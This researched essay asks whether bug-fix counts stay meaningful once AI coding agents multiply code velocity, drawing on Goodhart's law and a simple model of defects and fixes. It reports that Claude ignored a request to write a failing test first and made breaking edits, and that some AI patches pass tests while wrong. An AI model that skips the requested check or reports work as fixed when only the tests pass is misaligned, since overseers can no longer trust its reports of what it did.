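# Goodhart's law and bug-fix counts when AI speeds up coding

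## Bug counts, software quality and Goodhart's law

A bug, or defect, is a fault that makes software behave in ways its makers did not intend. Organisations that write software keep lists of known bugs, and many report how many they fixed in a month or a release. Goodhart's law is the usual reason for distrusting these counts, which people tend to take as a sign that the programmers are diligent or the software is improving. The law, an observation from monetary economics, says roughly that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. AI systems that write code quickly give another reason for caution, because faster coding can raise the count even when nobody is using it as a target.

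Suppose two teams each report 40 bug fixes in a month. One team spent the month fixing old bugs and changed little else, so its software now has about 40 fewer bugs. The other team shipped a lot of new code, which introduced 40 bugs that the team fixed the same month. Its software has at least as many bugs as before, because the team could only fix the new bugs that somebody noticed. A manager who sees only the two totals cannot tell which team's software has fewer bugs than before.

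### The life of a bug

Programmers change software through commits, which are recorded changes to the codebase (all the source code), each with a date, an author and a short description. In most teams, a programmer opens a pull request to propose merging one or more commits into the shared code. Before the merge, automated tests usually run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. A colleague also reads the change (code review). Quality assurance consists of tests, review and monitoring of the software in use. A coding agent is an AI system that edits and runs code by itself to complete a task, so a person may describe the task and see nothing more until a pull request appears. Code velocity is the amount of change a team merges per unit of time, measured in lines, commits or pull requests.

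Suppose that in March a programmer on a calendar application rewrites the code for repeating events, and the new code drops any event that runs past midnight. No test covers such events, the reviewer doesn't think of them, and the team merges the change. The bug exists from that moment. It is a regression, because the change broke something that used to work, and a latent defect, because nobody has found it yet. In April the company releases the new version, and the bug becomes an escaped defect, one that reached users undetected. In June a nurse complains that a night shift has disappeared from the calendar.

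The bug enters the tracker, the database in which a project keeps its bug reports, only at this point. WebKit's *Bug Life Cycle* describes what happens next in the open-source browser engine behind Apple's Safari. A new report starts as "unconfirmed". Somebody then checks whether it has enough information, whether the same fault has already been reported, and whether the problem still occurs in the latest code. Mozilla's *The Life of a Bug* calls this step triage. A report that passes becomes "new", and then "assigned" once its owner is satisfied that the problem is real. The owner or someone else proposes a repair, a reviewer approves it, and a person with permission to commit adds it to the shared code and marks the bug "fixed". The person who reported the bug then usually builds the repaired version and tries to reproduce the fault. The bug reopens if the fault recurs and otherwise becomes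 "verified". It becomes "closed" when a public release contains the repair, which is the date the nurse would care about.

Each of the common numbers therefore depends on a different event:

| Number | What adds to it | The calendar bug |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | The team merges a faulty change | March, with no record at the time |
| Found | Somebody notices the fault | June |
| Reported | A report enters the tracker | June |
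| Fixed | The team merges a repair | July, say |
| Closed | Varies by project | July or August |
| Still open | A report without a resolution | On the list from June to July |

"Closed" means different things in different projects. At WebKit, it means that the public has the repair. Mozilla's *Bug Statuses*, the guide to the tracker used for the Firefox browser, counts every report with a resolution as closed, and the possible resolutions include "invalid", "duplicate", "incomplete" and "wontfix" (a real bug that the project will never repair). A team could close 40 reports by those rules and fix nothing. Counting only "fixed" bugs would miss some real improvements, because Mozilla's "worksforme" resolution covers, among other things, bugs that have disappeared, probably because the repair of a different bug removed them.

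The tracker's history begins in June, and none of these statuses records the date in March when the fault was introduced. Only that date would distinguish the cleanup team from the feature team. Someone can often find it later by searching the commits for the change that caused the fault, but this is extra work that isn't needed to calculate the monthly total.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes building an application with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as the coding agent. Of the 833 commits, 202 (24%) were fixes, which Meiklejohn attributes to Claude's own mistakes. When asked to first write a failing test to prove what was broken, Claude would form a theory from the bug report and start editing at once. If the theory was wrong, the "fix" broke something else, which then needed its own fix. This is a real example of the feature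 team, though 202 fix commits are not 202 bugs. One chain of four fix commits began with a stray edit button, and the other three repaired unreliable tests and wrong assertions (the checks inside a test). A user would perhaps have seen only one fault, but a tally of fix commits would include all four.

### Why managers count bugs

Managers want to know whether their software is reliable, but reliability is hard to observe. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, a newsletter essay, argues that nobody can measure reliability but anybody can count the bugs in the tracker, and that fewer open bugs roughly means more reliability. Programmers already need the tracker to organise their work, so getting the count takes almost no extra work. The essay also describes, from experience, bug fixes that made a system less reliable without producing any new tracked bugs. The count can therefore improve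 while the software gets worse, even when nobody is being dishonest.

There is a respectable argument for counting all the same. Raymond Chen, a veteran Windows developer, wrote in Microsoft's *If you measure something, people will change their behavior* (2010) that nearly all software products gauge progress by the bugs outstanding and the bugs fixed. Some bugs are trivial and some are substantial. But if the mix of easy and hard ones is at least unbiased, the number of bugs is roughly proportional to the amount of work. (Chen's post then turns to a programmer who moved bugs onto colleagues' lists late at night, so the argument comes with a warning about gaming.)

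That supports using the count as a measure of work. Using it as a measure of quality also requires assuming that most of the bugs a team fixes are old ones, not ones introduced by this month's changes. This was easier to assume when people wrote all the code, at a fairly steady pace.

In the standard terminology, the target is what one cares about, and the proxy is what one measures instead because the target is hard to measure. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* gives lines of code as one of the oldest proxies for productivity. It argues that a team whose lines per developer rise by 40% after it adopts AI tools has measured verbosity, and a programmer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones shows up as a loss. The bug-fix count is also a proxy, and part of the trouble is that people use it for more than one target. Forty fixes may be fair evidence that both teams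 worked hard, but they are evidence of better software only for the cleanup team.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when the law acquired its name, a story he tells in his memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). Around 1970 the Bank asked him to find out whether the amount of money people wished to hold bore a predictable relation to incomes and interest rates. It did in the British data, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broader one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge. It also used the finding to argue for lifting the direct limits on bank lending, because if the demand for money responded to interest rates in a stable way, the Bank could keep control with interest rates alone.

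The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributes much of it to the regime change itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying much better interest. At one point, some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Meanwhile, the equation for M1 remained stable. In other developed countries, Goodhart found that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

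Goodhart included this observation as what the memoir calls "a jocular footnote" in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies the paper as "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) reproduces the law's original wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart writes that the line rested on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

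Steele uses wedding rings to explain how a real regularity can fail. Ring sales in April may well predict weddings in June, and births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. The correlation is not a coincidence, but it depends on arrangements that the policy would disrupt.

Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, and follows a very similar one that Keith Hoskin wrote the year before. Strathern gives the example of the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Her "target" is a proxy that has become a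 goal, a figure people are supposed to reach. This is easy to confuse with the use of "target" in the pair "proxy and target", where it means the thing the figure stands in for.

Hood and Piotrowska point out in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that the word "gaming" does not occur in Goodhart's formulation, although the popular version often calls cheating to mind. The banks of 1972 fit a reading without gaming, because they wanted deposits and had no interest in spoiling the Bank's equation. Later writers have distinguished several ways a proxy can fail, including cheating.

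The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) argues that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". This is close to Goodhart's law, but Campbell adds that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", damaging the work as well as the measure.

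Campbell's example is the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Officers under pressure to raise it can leave a citizen's complaint off the books until they have solved the case, which distorts only the statistic. But the pressure can also distort justice. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found burglars, caught in the act, who got lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to, and he believed that some of them were confessing to crimes they had not committed. The same paper gives a milder example that is closer to software. An employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. A programming team under pressure to show fixes has the same temptation to choose easy bugs over the ones that most need fixing.

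The volume of code changes is also rising, whether or not anybody sets a quota for bug fixes. DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"* quotes a Financial Times article on the value of AI, which reports that coders created or edited almost 300% more files and submitted 150% more work for review, while full software releases rose by 30%. All three measures rose, but the gap between them is a reason to ask which one someone means by velocity. More changes bring more chances to break things, even if each change is safer than before. Angel's *superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* (2026) gives an example in which ten times the changes at half the defect rate yield five times the bugs. LeadDev's *You didn't create more bugs, you just found them faster* (2026) warns engineering managers that bug counts are harder to interpret when teams ship more, because the counts should rise with volume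 anyway.

Goodhart argued in 1975 that past statistical relationships depended on the policy of the time, so if the policy changed there was, in the words Steele quotes, "no guarantee of their exact continuation in the future". That sentence fits bug-fix counts better than his famous one does. People came to rely on whatever relationship existed between bug fixes and software quality when code arrived at the speed of human typing and review. It is therefore unclear what a rising bug-fix count shows about quality when code velocity is rising too.

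## How writing code faster raises the number of bug fixes

Angel calculates the number of bugs by multiplying the number of changes by the average number of bugs per change. In the example, the human developer introduces a bug in 10% of changes and the AI in 5%, but the AI submits ten times as many changes, so it introduces five times as many bugs. If the AI had twice the human's speed and twice the defect rate, it would introduce four times as many.

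The number of new defects rises unless the defect rate falls by at least the same factor as velocity rises. A team that merges ten times as many changes would have to cut its defect rate from 10% to 1% to avoid adding more defects than before. At the 5% rate of Angel's hypothetical AI, it would add five times as many.

Estimates of the starting rate vary a lot, but only the ratios matter here. Angel quotes a range of 5% to over 30% for human teams, from surveys by DX, a company that measures how software teams perform. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* gives an industry benchmark of 4%, with many organisations now varying by three percentage points in either direction. For Firefox, *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 11,910 pull requests, or 12.2% of all changes, introduced new bugs despite automated tests and code review. This figure is conservative because people never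 find some bugs and don't always link the others to the change that caused them.

### From defects to fixes

Getting from the bugs a team introduces to the bugs it fixes takes two more facts: how many of its bugs the team catches, and how often its repairs are themselves faulty. So let

- *v* be the number of changes the team merges in a month, leaving out bug fixes;
- *d* be the average number of defects in each of those changes;
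- *s* be the share of new defects that the team sooner or later finds and fixes;
- *q* be the average number of new defects that each fix introduces.

Suppose these four numbers have held steady for long enough that delays in finding bugs no longer matter, and call the number of fixes in a month *F*. Ordinary changes introduce *vd* defects a month, and fixes introduce another *qF*. The team fixes a share *s* of the total:

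*F* = *s*(*vd* + *qF*)

Moving the terms with *F* to one side gives *F*(1 − *sq*) = *svd*, and so

*F* = *svd* / (1 − *sq*)

The total number of new defects is *F*/*s*, or *vd*/(1 − *sq*). The team never fixes the remaining share, 1 − *s*, so the number of defects it leaves behind each month is

*U* = (1 − *s*)*vd* / (1 − *sq*)

The denominator accounts for fixes that introduce new defects. Each of the team's first *svd* fixes introduces *q* defects, and the team fixes a share *s* of them. Each fix therefore leads on average to *sq* more, each of those to another *sq*, and so on. The sum 1 + *sq* + (*sq*)² + … equals 1/(1 − *sq*) if *sq* is below 1. If *sq* is 1 or more, there is no steady state, because each fix leads on average to at least one more.

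Now compare a team before and after it adopts coding agents. The numbers are invented, but none of them is outlandish.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month (*v*) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Defects per change (*d*) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share found and fixed (*s*) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| New defects per fix (*q*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New defects a month | 10.9 | 53.8 |
| Fixes a month (*F*) | 8.7 | 37.6 |
| Defects left behind a month (*U*) | 2.2 | 16.1 |

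Fixes rise by a factor of about 4.3, and defects left behind rise by a factor of about 7.4. Because *U* is a monthly flow, these defects accumulate unless the team deletes the code that contains them, reaching about 26 over a year before the change and 194 over a year after it. The extra fixes are all genuine, since nobody has relabelled a report or split a repair in two to raise the count.

The table assumes that the share of defects caught falls from 80% to 70% as the volume grows. If it had stayed at 80%, fixes and leftover defects would both have risen exactly fivefold, to 43.5 and 10.9. Weaker checking therefore lowers the fix count while making the software worse. To leave behind no more defects than before while catching only 70% of them, the team would have to cut its defect rate by a factor of about 15, rather than the ten needed at 80%.

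Careless repairs raise the number of fixes. If the faster team's *q*, the rate of botched repairs, rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its fixes rise from 37.6 to 44.3 a month, and its leftover defects rise from 16.1 to 19. The more careless team would therefore rank higher by monthly fixes.

The most useful number would be the ratio of fixes to missed defects, *F*/*U*. It equals *s*/(1 − *s*), which is four before the change and 2.3 after it. The tracker doesn't contain this ratio, because calculating *s* requires knowing how many bugs nobody has noticed.

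### How often a fix needs another fix

The value of 0.1 for *q* is close to what the best recent data suggest. The Linux kernel has an unusually good record of its repairs because developners normally tag each fix with the earlier commit that caused the problem. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, used these tags to count how often fixes later needed fixing. Fixes from 2018 to 2023 needed an average of 0.076 follow-up fixes each within two years, and Beale estimates about 0.09 within five years.

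Strictly, that measures *sq*, because a faulty repair enters the data only when somebody finds and fixes the fault. If kernel developers catch 80% of such faults, *q* is between about 0.095 and 0.11. Beale also derives the expected work per bug as the average size of a fix divided by one minus the follow-up rate, which has the same form as the formula for *F*. At a follow-up rate of 0.076, repairs of repairs add about 8% to the total.

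The average number of follow-ups rises steeply with the size of the fix. Kernel fixes of one or two lines drew an average of 0.023 follow-ups within two years, while fixes of 161 to 320 lines drew 0.57. At equal size and age, a fix draws about 14% more follow-ups than an ordinary commit. Fixes as a group draw fewer only because they are small, with a median of six lines.

Some follow-ups finish an incomplete repair and others remove a new bug, and Beale has not separated the two kinds. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an incomplete repair in the kernel's XFS file system. To stop an attacker from supplying an overly large count, a developer added a check that rejected any value above a maximum. But the code stored the count as a signed integer, so a large enough value could be read as negative and pass the check. The second patch, 18 days later, made the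 variable unsigned.

Among 25,113 publicly catalogued security flaws with open-source patches, Qi and colleagues found incomplete first fixes for 641 (2.6%) and fixes that introduced new bugs for 119 (0.5%). These counts are minimums, because the researchers checked only those flaws for which the US National Vulnerability Database linked to more than one patch. They therefore missed any faulty fix whose follow-up patch wasn't recorded in the database.

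Older estimates are mostly higher:

- Yin and colleagues (2011) studied fixes for bugs that had reached users of four large operating systems. At least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect, according to the summary in *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022). Developers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.
- Li and Paxson (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimated that 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% broke something else. They checked by hand a sample of 50 flaws that had several commits over more than a day, then extrapolated to all 3,094 flaws in their data. They considered this an underestimate, partly because some recent fixes hadn't yet had time to fail. The median incomplete fix waited about six months for its sequel.
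- *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found new bugs in 29 of 100 randomly chosen fixes for neural-network code on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

The definitions differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but the argument doesn't depend on one. With *q* anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3, the faster team in the table would record between 36 and 44 fixes a month, compared with 8.7 before. Most of the rise comes from *v* and *d*.

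AI-written fixes can pass the tests without being correct, so everybody counts the bug as fixed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two estimates from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests. Across three systems, an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. An earlier study found that 12.75% of the patches from an agent running GPT-4 passed but were wrong. These rates are in the same range as those for human fixes, though the AI systems are now old.

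An AI told repeatedly to fix bugs can break code that works. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) tested this in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, using human solutions to 20 programming-contest problems, some correct and some not. In each round, they told a model to fix the most important bug, then gave it the resulting program in the next round with the same instruction. The model had no memory of earlier rounds and no test results. Starting from correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (a small Google model) broke a working program in 29% of rounds and repaired a broken one in 6%. The rates of damage and repair were closer when the model rewrote the whole file instead of one passage at a time. Many runs ended in a loop in which the model made a change and later undid it.

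Wang-Lin and colleagues tested only two small models, well behind current ones, under conditions that a sensible team would avoid. Still, the formulas above assume that each fix removes a real defect, and many in this experiment didn't, so someone counting those edits as fixes could have made the total as high as they liked.

### The same count from old bugs

The cleanup team's work fits into the same formula. Let *c* be the number of old bugs a team finds and fixes in a month, on top of its share of the new ones. Then *F* = *s*(*vd* + *qF*) + *c*, which gives

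*F* = (*svd* + *c*) / (1 − *sq*)

If the slower team, with its 100 changes a month and 10% defect rate, also clears 26.6 old bugs a month, it records 37.6 fixes, the same number as the team with 1,000 changes. But it introduces only 13.8 defects that month (10 from ordinary changes and 3.8 from faulty fixes), so the number of bugs in its software falls by about 24. The faster team has the same *F* but introduces 53.8 defects, so its software gains about 16 bugs.

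The old bugs eventually run out. If there were 500, this team would take about a year and a half to fix them. If the count of fixes stays high for much longer than the old bugs could plausibly last, that is some evidence that new code is adding bugs. The evidence is weak because no one knows how many old bugs there were.

The kernel in 2026 looks a lot like the cleanup case, as does Firefox. Kernel developers recorded about 1,200 tagged fixes a month through 2025, and between 2,300 and 3,200 a month from April to September 2026. Faster coding can't explain the rise, because Beale found that the volume of commits stayed between 84,000 and 93,000 a year from 2023 to 2026. Instead, fixes shifted toward older code. Fixes to code less than six months old stayed at 400 to 600 a month, while fixes to code more than five years old rose from about 250 to about 1,400.

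The rise in fixes to older code probably means that people got better at finding bugs, since a commit from 2018 doesn't gain defects with age, although later changes nearby can sometimes make a harmless flaw harmful. Beale considers the evidence that AI caused this improvement strong but circumstantial. Contributors declared AI help in about 30% of the fixes to older code, and much of the rest of the increase came from people new to the kernel. Unless defects per commit also jumped, the number of latent bugs in the kernel is now shrinking or growing more slowly than before. Beale could not estimate how many are left, and the rate of discovery in old code showed no sign of peaking.

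Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has a smaller example. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in the company's API. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also reports that those errors became a thousand times rarer. That is better evidence of improvement than the number of fixes, because a team that was introducing more bugs could also have shipped 800 fixes.

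### When the team cannot fix everything it finds

Now suppose the team can fix at most 20 bugs a month, rather than every bug it finds. The slower team makes only 8.7 fixes a month, so the limit doesn't affect it. The faster team, with 1,000 changes a month, introduces 52 defects, 50 from ordinary changes and two from its 20 fixes. It finds 36.4 of them, fixes 20 and adds 16.4 to its list of known bugs. The other 15.6 remain undiscovered. If the team then doubles its output to 2,000 changes a month, it still records 20 fixes, but the list grows by 51.4 bugs a month.

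At this team's defect rate, the limit takes hold at about 530 changes a month. Beyond that, the fix count stays flat whatever happens to the software, which could wrongly reassure someone who has learned to distrust a rising count. The number of open bugs does reveal the problem, but only the part people have found.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the same situation for security flaws. The backlog grows by the number of findings that need action, minus the number of repairs, which can't exceed the team's capacity. The model also includes the pool of flaws that nobody has found yet. If new code adds no flaws to the pool, faster discovery eventually empties it and the rush ends. If new code keeps adding flaws, findings continue indefinitely at a steady rate, and the backlog stays under control only if the team's average capacity exceeds that rate. Faghani adds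 that an overloaded team gets worse at sorting urgent flaws from trivial ones. So 20 fixes in an overloaded month may do less good than 20 in a quiet one. The model's results come from equations and simulations, not from data on a real organisation.

*Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, argues that AI has made bugs easy to find but no easier to fix, and that the backlog is growing because the capacity to fix bugs is limited, not because software quality has declined. That explanation fits a large stock of old bugs and a fixed number of people to fix them, but it fits less well where the same AI tools are also producing much more new code.

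The signs of strain in the kernel are mixed. People were evidently still getting fixes merged, but with less testing than before. Beale compared fixes to older code in April to September 2026 with those in the same months of 2025 and found that their number had tripled. The share with a recorded review fell only from 54% to 49%, because there were more reviewers and each reviewed more fixes, but the share with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%. The usual time from writing a fix to merging it barely changed, at around five days.

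### The argument and its objections

The worry about bug-fix counts combines four premises:

- Teams merge more changes than they used to.
- Their defect rate falls by a smaller factor than their velocity rises.
- They go on finding and fixing a good share of the defects.
- Readers take the number of fixes as a sign of quality or productivity.

Each of the four premises is open to dispute, but if all are true, the number of bug fixes will rise because there are more defects, and readers will mistake the rise for an improvement.

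In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was about four times as much output as without AI, and the company suspects that even this was somewhat high. But the number of lines may be the better measure for predicting defects, since a line that adds little value can still contain a bug.

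Anthropic is not a typical company. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies. Its *2026 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) describes a small group of top performers who ship faster and more reliably than ever, and a majority for whom more code has meant *fewer* changes reaching customers. In that majority, review is slower, and more changes fail when teams try to combine them. The velocity premise is false for these teams if velocity means releases. It could still be true if velocity means merged code, which is where programmers' own bug reports come from.

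Counting pull requests is also a problem because they are getting bigger. DX found that their size nearly doubled. By Beale's kernel figures, an ordinary commit of twice the size needs about 1.7 times as many follow-up fixes, so *d* can rise just because people put more into each change.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that caused them and found mostly no significant difference between agents' pull requests and people's, with the agents improving over time. That is a fair reply to the claim that AI code is especially buggy. But even if AI code is better than human code, the total number of defects still rises unless the defect rate falls enough to offset the extra volume. At the same defect rate, eight times as much code has eight times as many defects.

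To keep the number of bug fixes from rising, the defect rate would have to fall by seven-eighths. AI review before merging could provide part of that reduction. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had read every change. Catching the same share of all defects would cut the rate by a third. Models are improving quickly, and a later one might achieve the rest of the reduction, but coding speed may also increase in the meantime.

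The count of bug fixes may not rise if people don't keep finding and fixing the bugs, as with the team stuck at 20 a month. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck as it pushes more code around the organisation. But agents can fix bugs as well as write features. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects during 2025 and looked for later ones that corrected them within 30 days. The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the corrections. So the capacity to fix the more obvious bugs may grow along with the capacity to create them. This makes an inflated count more likely, though it applies less to bugs that take years to surface.

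Readers don't always admire a high count of bug fixes. In July 2026 Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities, a record. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported that experts took this as a sign of the growing volume of flaws that defenders have to deal with, and one of them said a "bug apocalypse" had arrived.

People who have to install 600 patches have good reason to see them as bad news. Inside a company, a high count is more likely to be taken as good news, because of the long habit of measuring a product's progress by its fixed bugs, which Chen described at Microsoft in 2010. Fixes by AI agents can also be read too favorably. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) warns against judging them by whether they get merged, since faster merging and higher acceptance did not consistently go with better code afterwards. But treating a high count as bad news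 can be just as mistaken. If most of a record batch consists of old flaws that AI has only now made easy to find, the software is getting safer.

Even if all four premises hold, more leftover defects aren't necessarily bad, because the faster team also produces ten times as many changes. It leaves 0.016 defects per change, compared with the slower team's 0.022. If every change does the same amount of good and every leftover defect does the same amount of harm, the faster team comes out ahead unless a defect does more than about 64 times as much harm as a change does good. The slower team already does more harm than good once that ratio exceeds 46, so on these assumptions the faster team does better whenever the software was worth writing at all.

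This argument is weakest where it assumes that the extra changes are worth as much as the original ones. Teams presumably did the most valuable work first, when code took more work to write. Anthropic says its staff now use Claude for things that otherwise wouldn't have been done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, some of which may be very useful and some not. If each of the 900 extra changes is worth a tenth of an original one, the limit drops from 64 to about 6, and a single bad defect in a payroll system or a hospital's calendar could easily exceed that. Defects also do more harm in one large program, where every user is exposed to all of them, than spread over many small programs, where each affects a few people. Angel grants that none of this is a problem for disposable software, and expects people to write tens or hundreds of times as much code as before, with a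 smaller share of it worth keeping.

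## Whether an inflated fix count is a case of Goodhart's law

When the team in the flow model went from 100 changes a month to 1,000, its fixes rose from 8.7 a month to 37.6. Nobody in the model was trying to raise the count, or even needed to know what it was. That makes it hard to blame Goodhart's law, which in Strathern's popular wording says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

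People who invoke the law tend to lump together three different things:

- A change in exposure. More code means more chances for bugs, just as a delivery company that goes from ten vans to a hundred will probably have more accidents, even if its drivers improve.
- A proxy used outside the conditions in which it was informative. Suppose a manager noticed over the years that customers complained less after months with many fixes. That held while the team wrote about the same amount of code every month, and the manager goes on believing it after the amount changes.
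- Optimisation of the proxy. Somebody sees the count and tries to raise it, or uses it to choose between teams or tools.

All of these can happen at once, but they have different remedies. Dividing fixes by the number of changes corrects for exposure but does little about a programmer who pads the count.

### What Goodhart's 1975 statement covers

Goodhart's famous sentence is about optimisation, or at least control. It describes a regularity that collapses once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the version in his memoir, this happens when a government "seeks to rely on" the regularity for control. Neither version covers a number that rises while nobody is using it.

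His evidence was also about control. In *Goodhart's law*, he grants that the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of the early 1970s would have disturbed the equations anyway. But the measures of money that central banks hadn't targeted held up better through the same shocks, so they served as a rough comparison group. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes a similar finding by Andersen (1985). In each of several developed economies, the targeted measure of money had a different relationship to the economy from the untargeted ones.

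Goodhart also describes how controls later affected £M3. In the 1970s the Bank of England at times limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits, a scheme nicknamed the corset. Banks found ways to do the same business through channels that £M3 didn't include. When the scheme ended in the summer of 1980, the business moved back, and £M3 rose by nearly 5% in a month, more than double what Goodhart and his colleagues had predicted. The same could happen on a software team if its manager punished people for open bugs and then stopped. Programmers would move the bugs from their private notes to the tracker, and the count of open bugs would jump even though the software hadn't changed.

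Goodhart also gave a less famous warning, which Steele quotes, that relationships may not outlast a change of policy. This warning does cover proxies used outside their old conditions, since adopting coding agents is a change of policy. In 1971, however, the Bank of England used its equation to argue for the new regime, whereas companies don't usually adopt coding agents because of their bug-fix statistics.

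In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas turned this warning into a general argument, now known as the Lucas critique. Relationships in past data partly reflect how people responded to the policy of the time. If the policy changes, people decide differently, so the old relationship is a poor guide to the new policy's effects. Steele considers this slightly less pessimistic than Goodhart's law because Lucas offered a solution, modelling how people will react to the new policy. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is more general because it also applies to the authorities. Once they have set a target, they want to be seen to meet it and may tolerate manipulation of the figure. For example, a manager who has promised the board 500 bug fixes a quarter has little reason to check how many of them corrected mistakes in the previous week's work.

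Lucas's solution for bug counts would be to stop extrapolating from old totals and work from the factors that produce them: velocity, the defect rate, the share of defects caught and the quality of repairs. The flow model does this, but it treats all four factors as given, and some of them depend on how people react. A reviewer who used to read five changes a day and now gets fifty will probably read each one less carefully.

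### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal, meaning what one cares about, to collapse. By that definition, the rise from 8.7 fixes to 37.6 is not a Goodhart effect, because optimisation didn't cause it. The paper's four variants describe what can go wrong once somebody starts to use the count. Manheim and Garrabrant say their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

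The *regressional* variant needs only a noisy proxy and somebody who selects on it. Suppose a manager ranks teams by bug fixes, and each team's score is its quality plus some unrelated noise, both measured from the average and both following a bell curve. The best estimate of a team's quality is then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variance, a team that scores 3 points above average probably has quality only about 1.5 points above average. If some teams adopt coding agents and others don't, the scores will differ more for reasons unrelated to quality. If the variance of the noise grows to three times that of quality, the same score would suggest quality only about 0.75 points above average.

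*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as apparently the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" That means shrinking the estimate, as the formula does. The top team is still the best bet, but a less impressive one. However, this requires knowing how noisy the count is, and people usually find that out by watching whether high scores last. Luck would even out over a few months. But a team that merges ten times as many changes as the others will probably lead the table every month, which will make the manager more confident in the ranking.

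*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any natural definition that includes it would be very broad. The monetary evidence supports this. Central banks tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable record, and such a record is partly luck, so the chosen measure was likely to be less stable later. But if the luck had only run out, the chosen measures would have been about as unreliable as the others, and Goodhart found that they were the least reliable.

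In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. First, the relationship may always have been a simplification that was good enough for the cases people had seen. The slower team in the flow model leaves one bug behind for every four it fixes. A manager who applied that ratio to the faster team's 37.6 fixes would expect 9.4 leftover bugs, but the model gives 16.1 because checking has become weaker. Second, the regime may change, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument was built for and the readings come out too low. The fix count has a similar limit for the team that can fix at most 20 bugs a month.

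In both examples, the team moved into the new range because it coded faster, not because anyone selected on the count. The mistake is the same as in the extremal variant, but the cause is different. The mistake becomes a true Goodhart effect if the manager picks teams with extreme counts, since most of those teams will have extreme velocity.

The *causal* variant arises when somebody intervenes to raise the proxy. Suppose teams with time set aside for maintenance used to fix more bugs and also wrote better tests, so fixes and quality rose together. A manager who sees the correlation orders every team to fix 40 bugs a month but gives them no extra time. The teams may meet the target by writing fewer tests. The manager could also count every follow-up commit as a separate fix, which would raise the count without changing anything else. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this variant doesn't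 require any misunderstanding of the original relationship, because the intervention changes it. They give the example of someone who uses wind measurements to site windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind.

The *adversarial* variant requires someone else with different goals. A programmer credited for fixes can merge careless code and then take credit for repairing it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of response to a "supposed" case in colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Bonuses for fixes strengthen the temptation, but promotion or praise can be enough.

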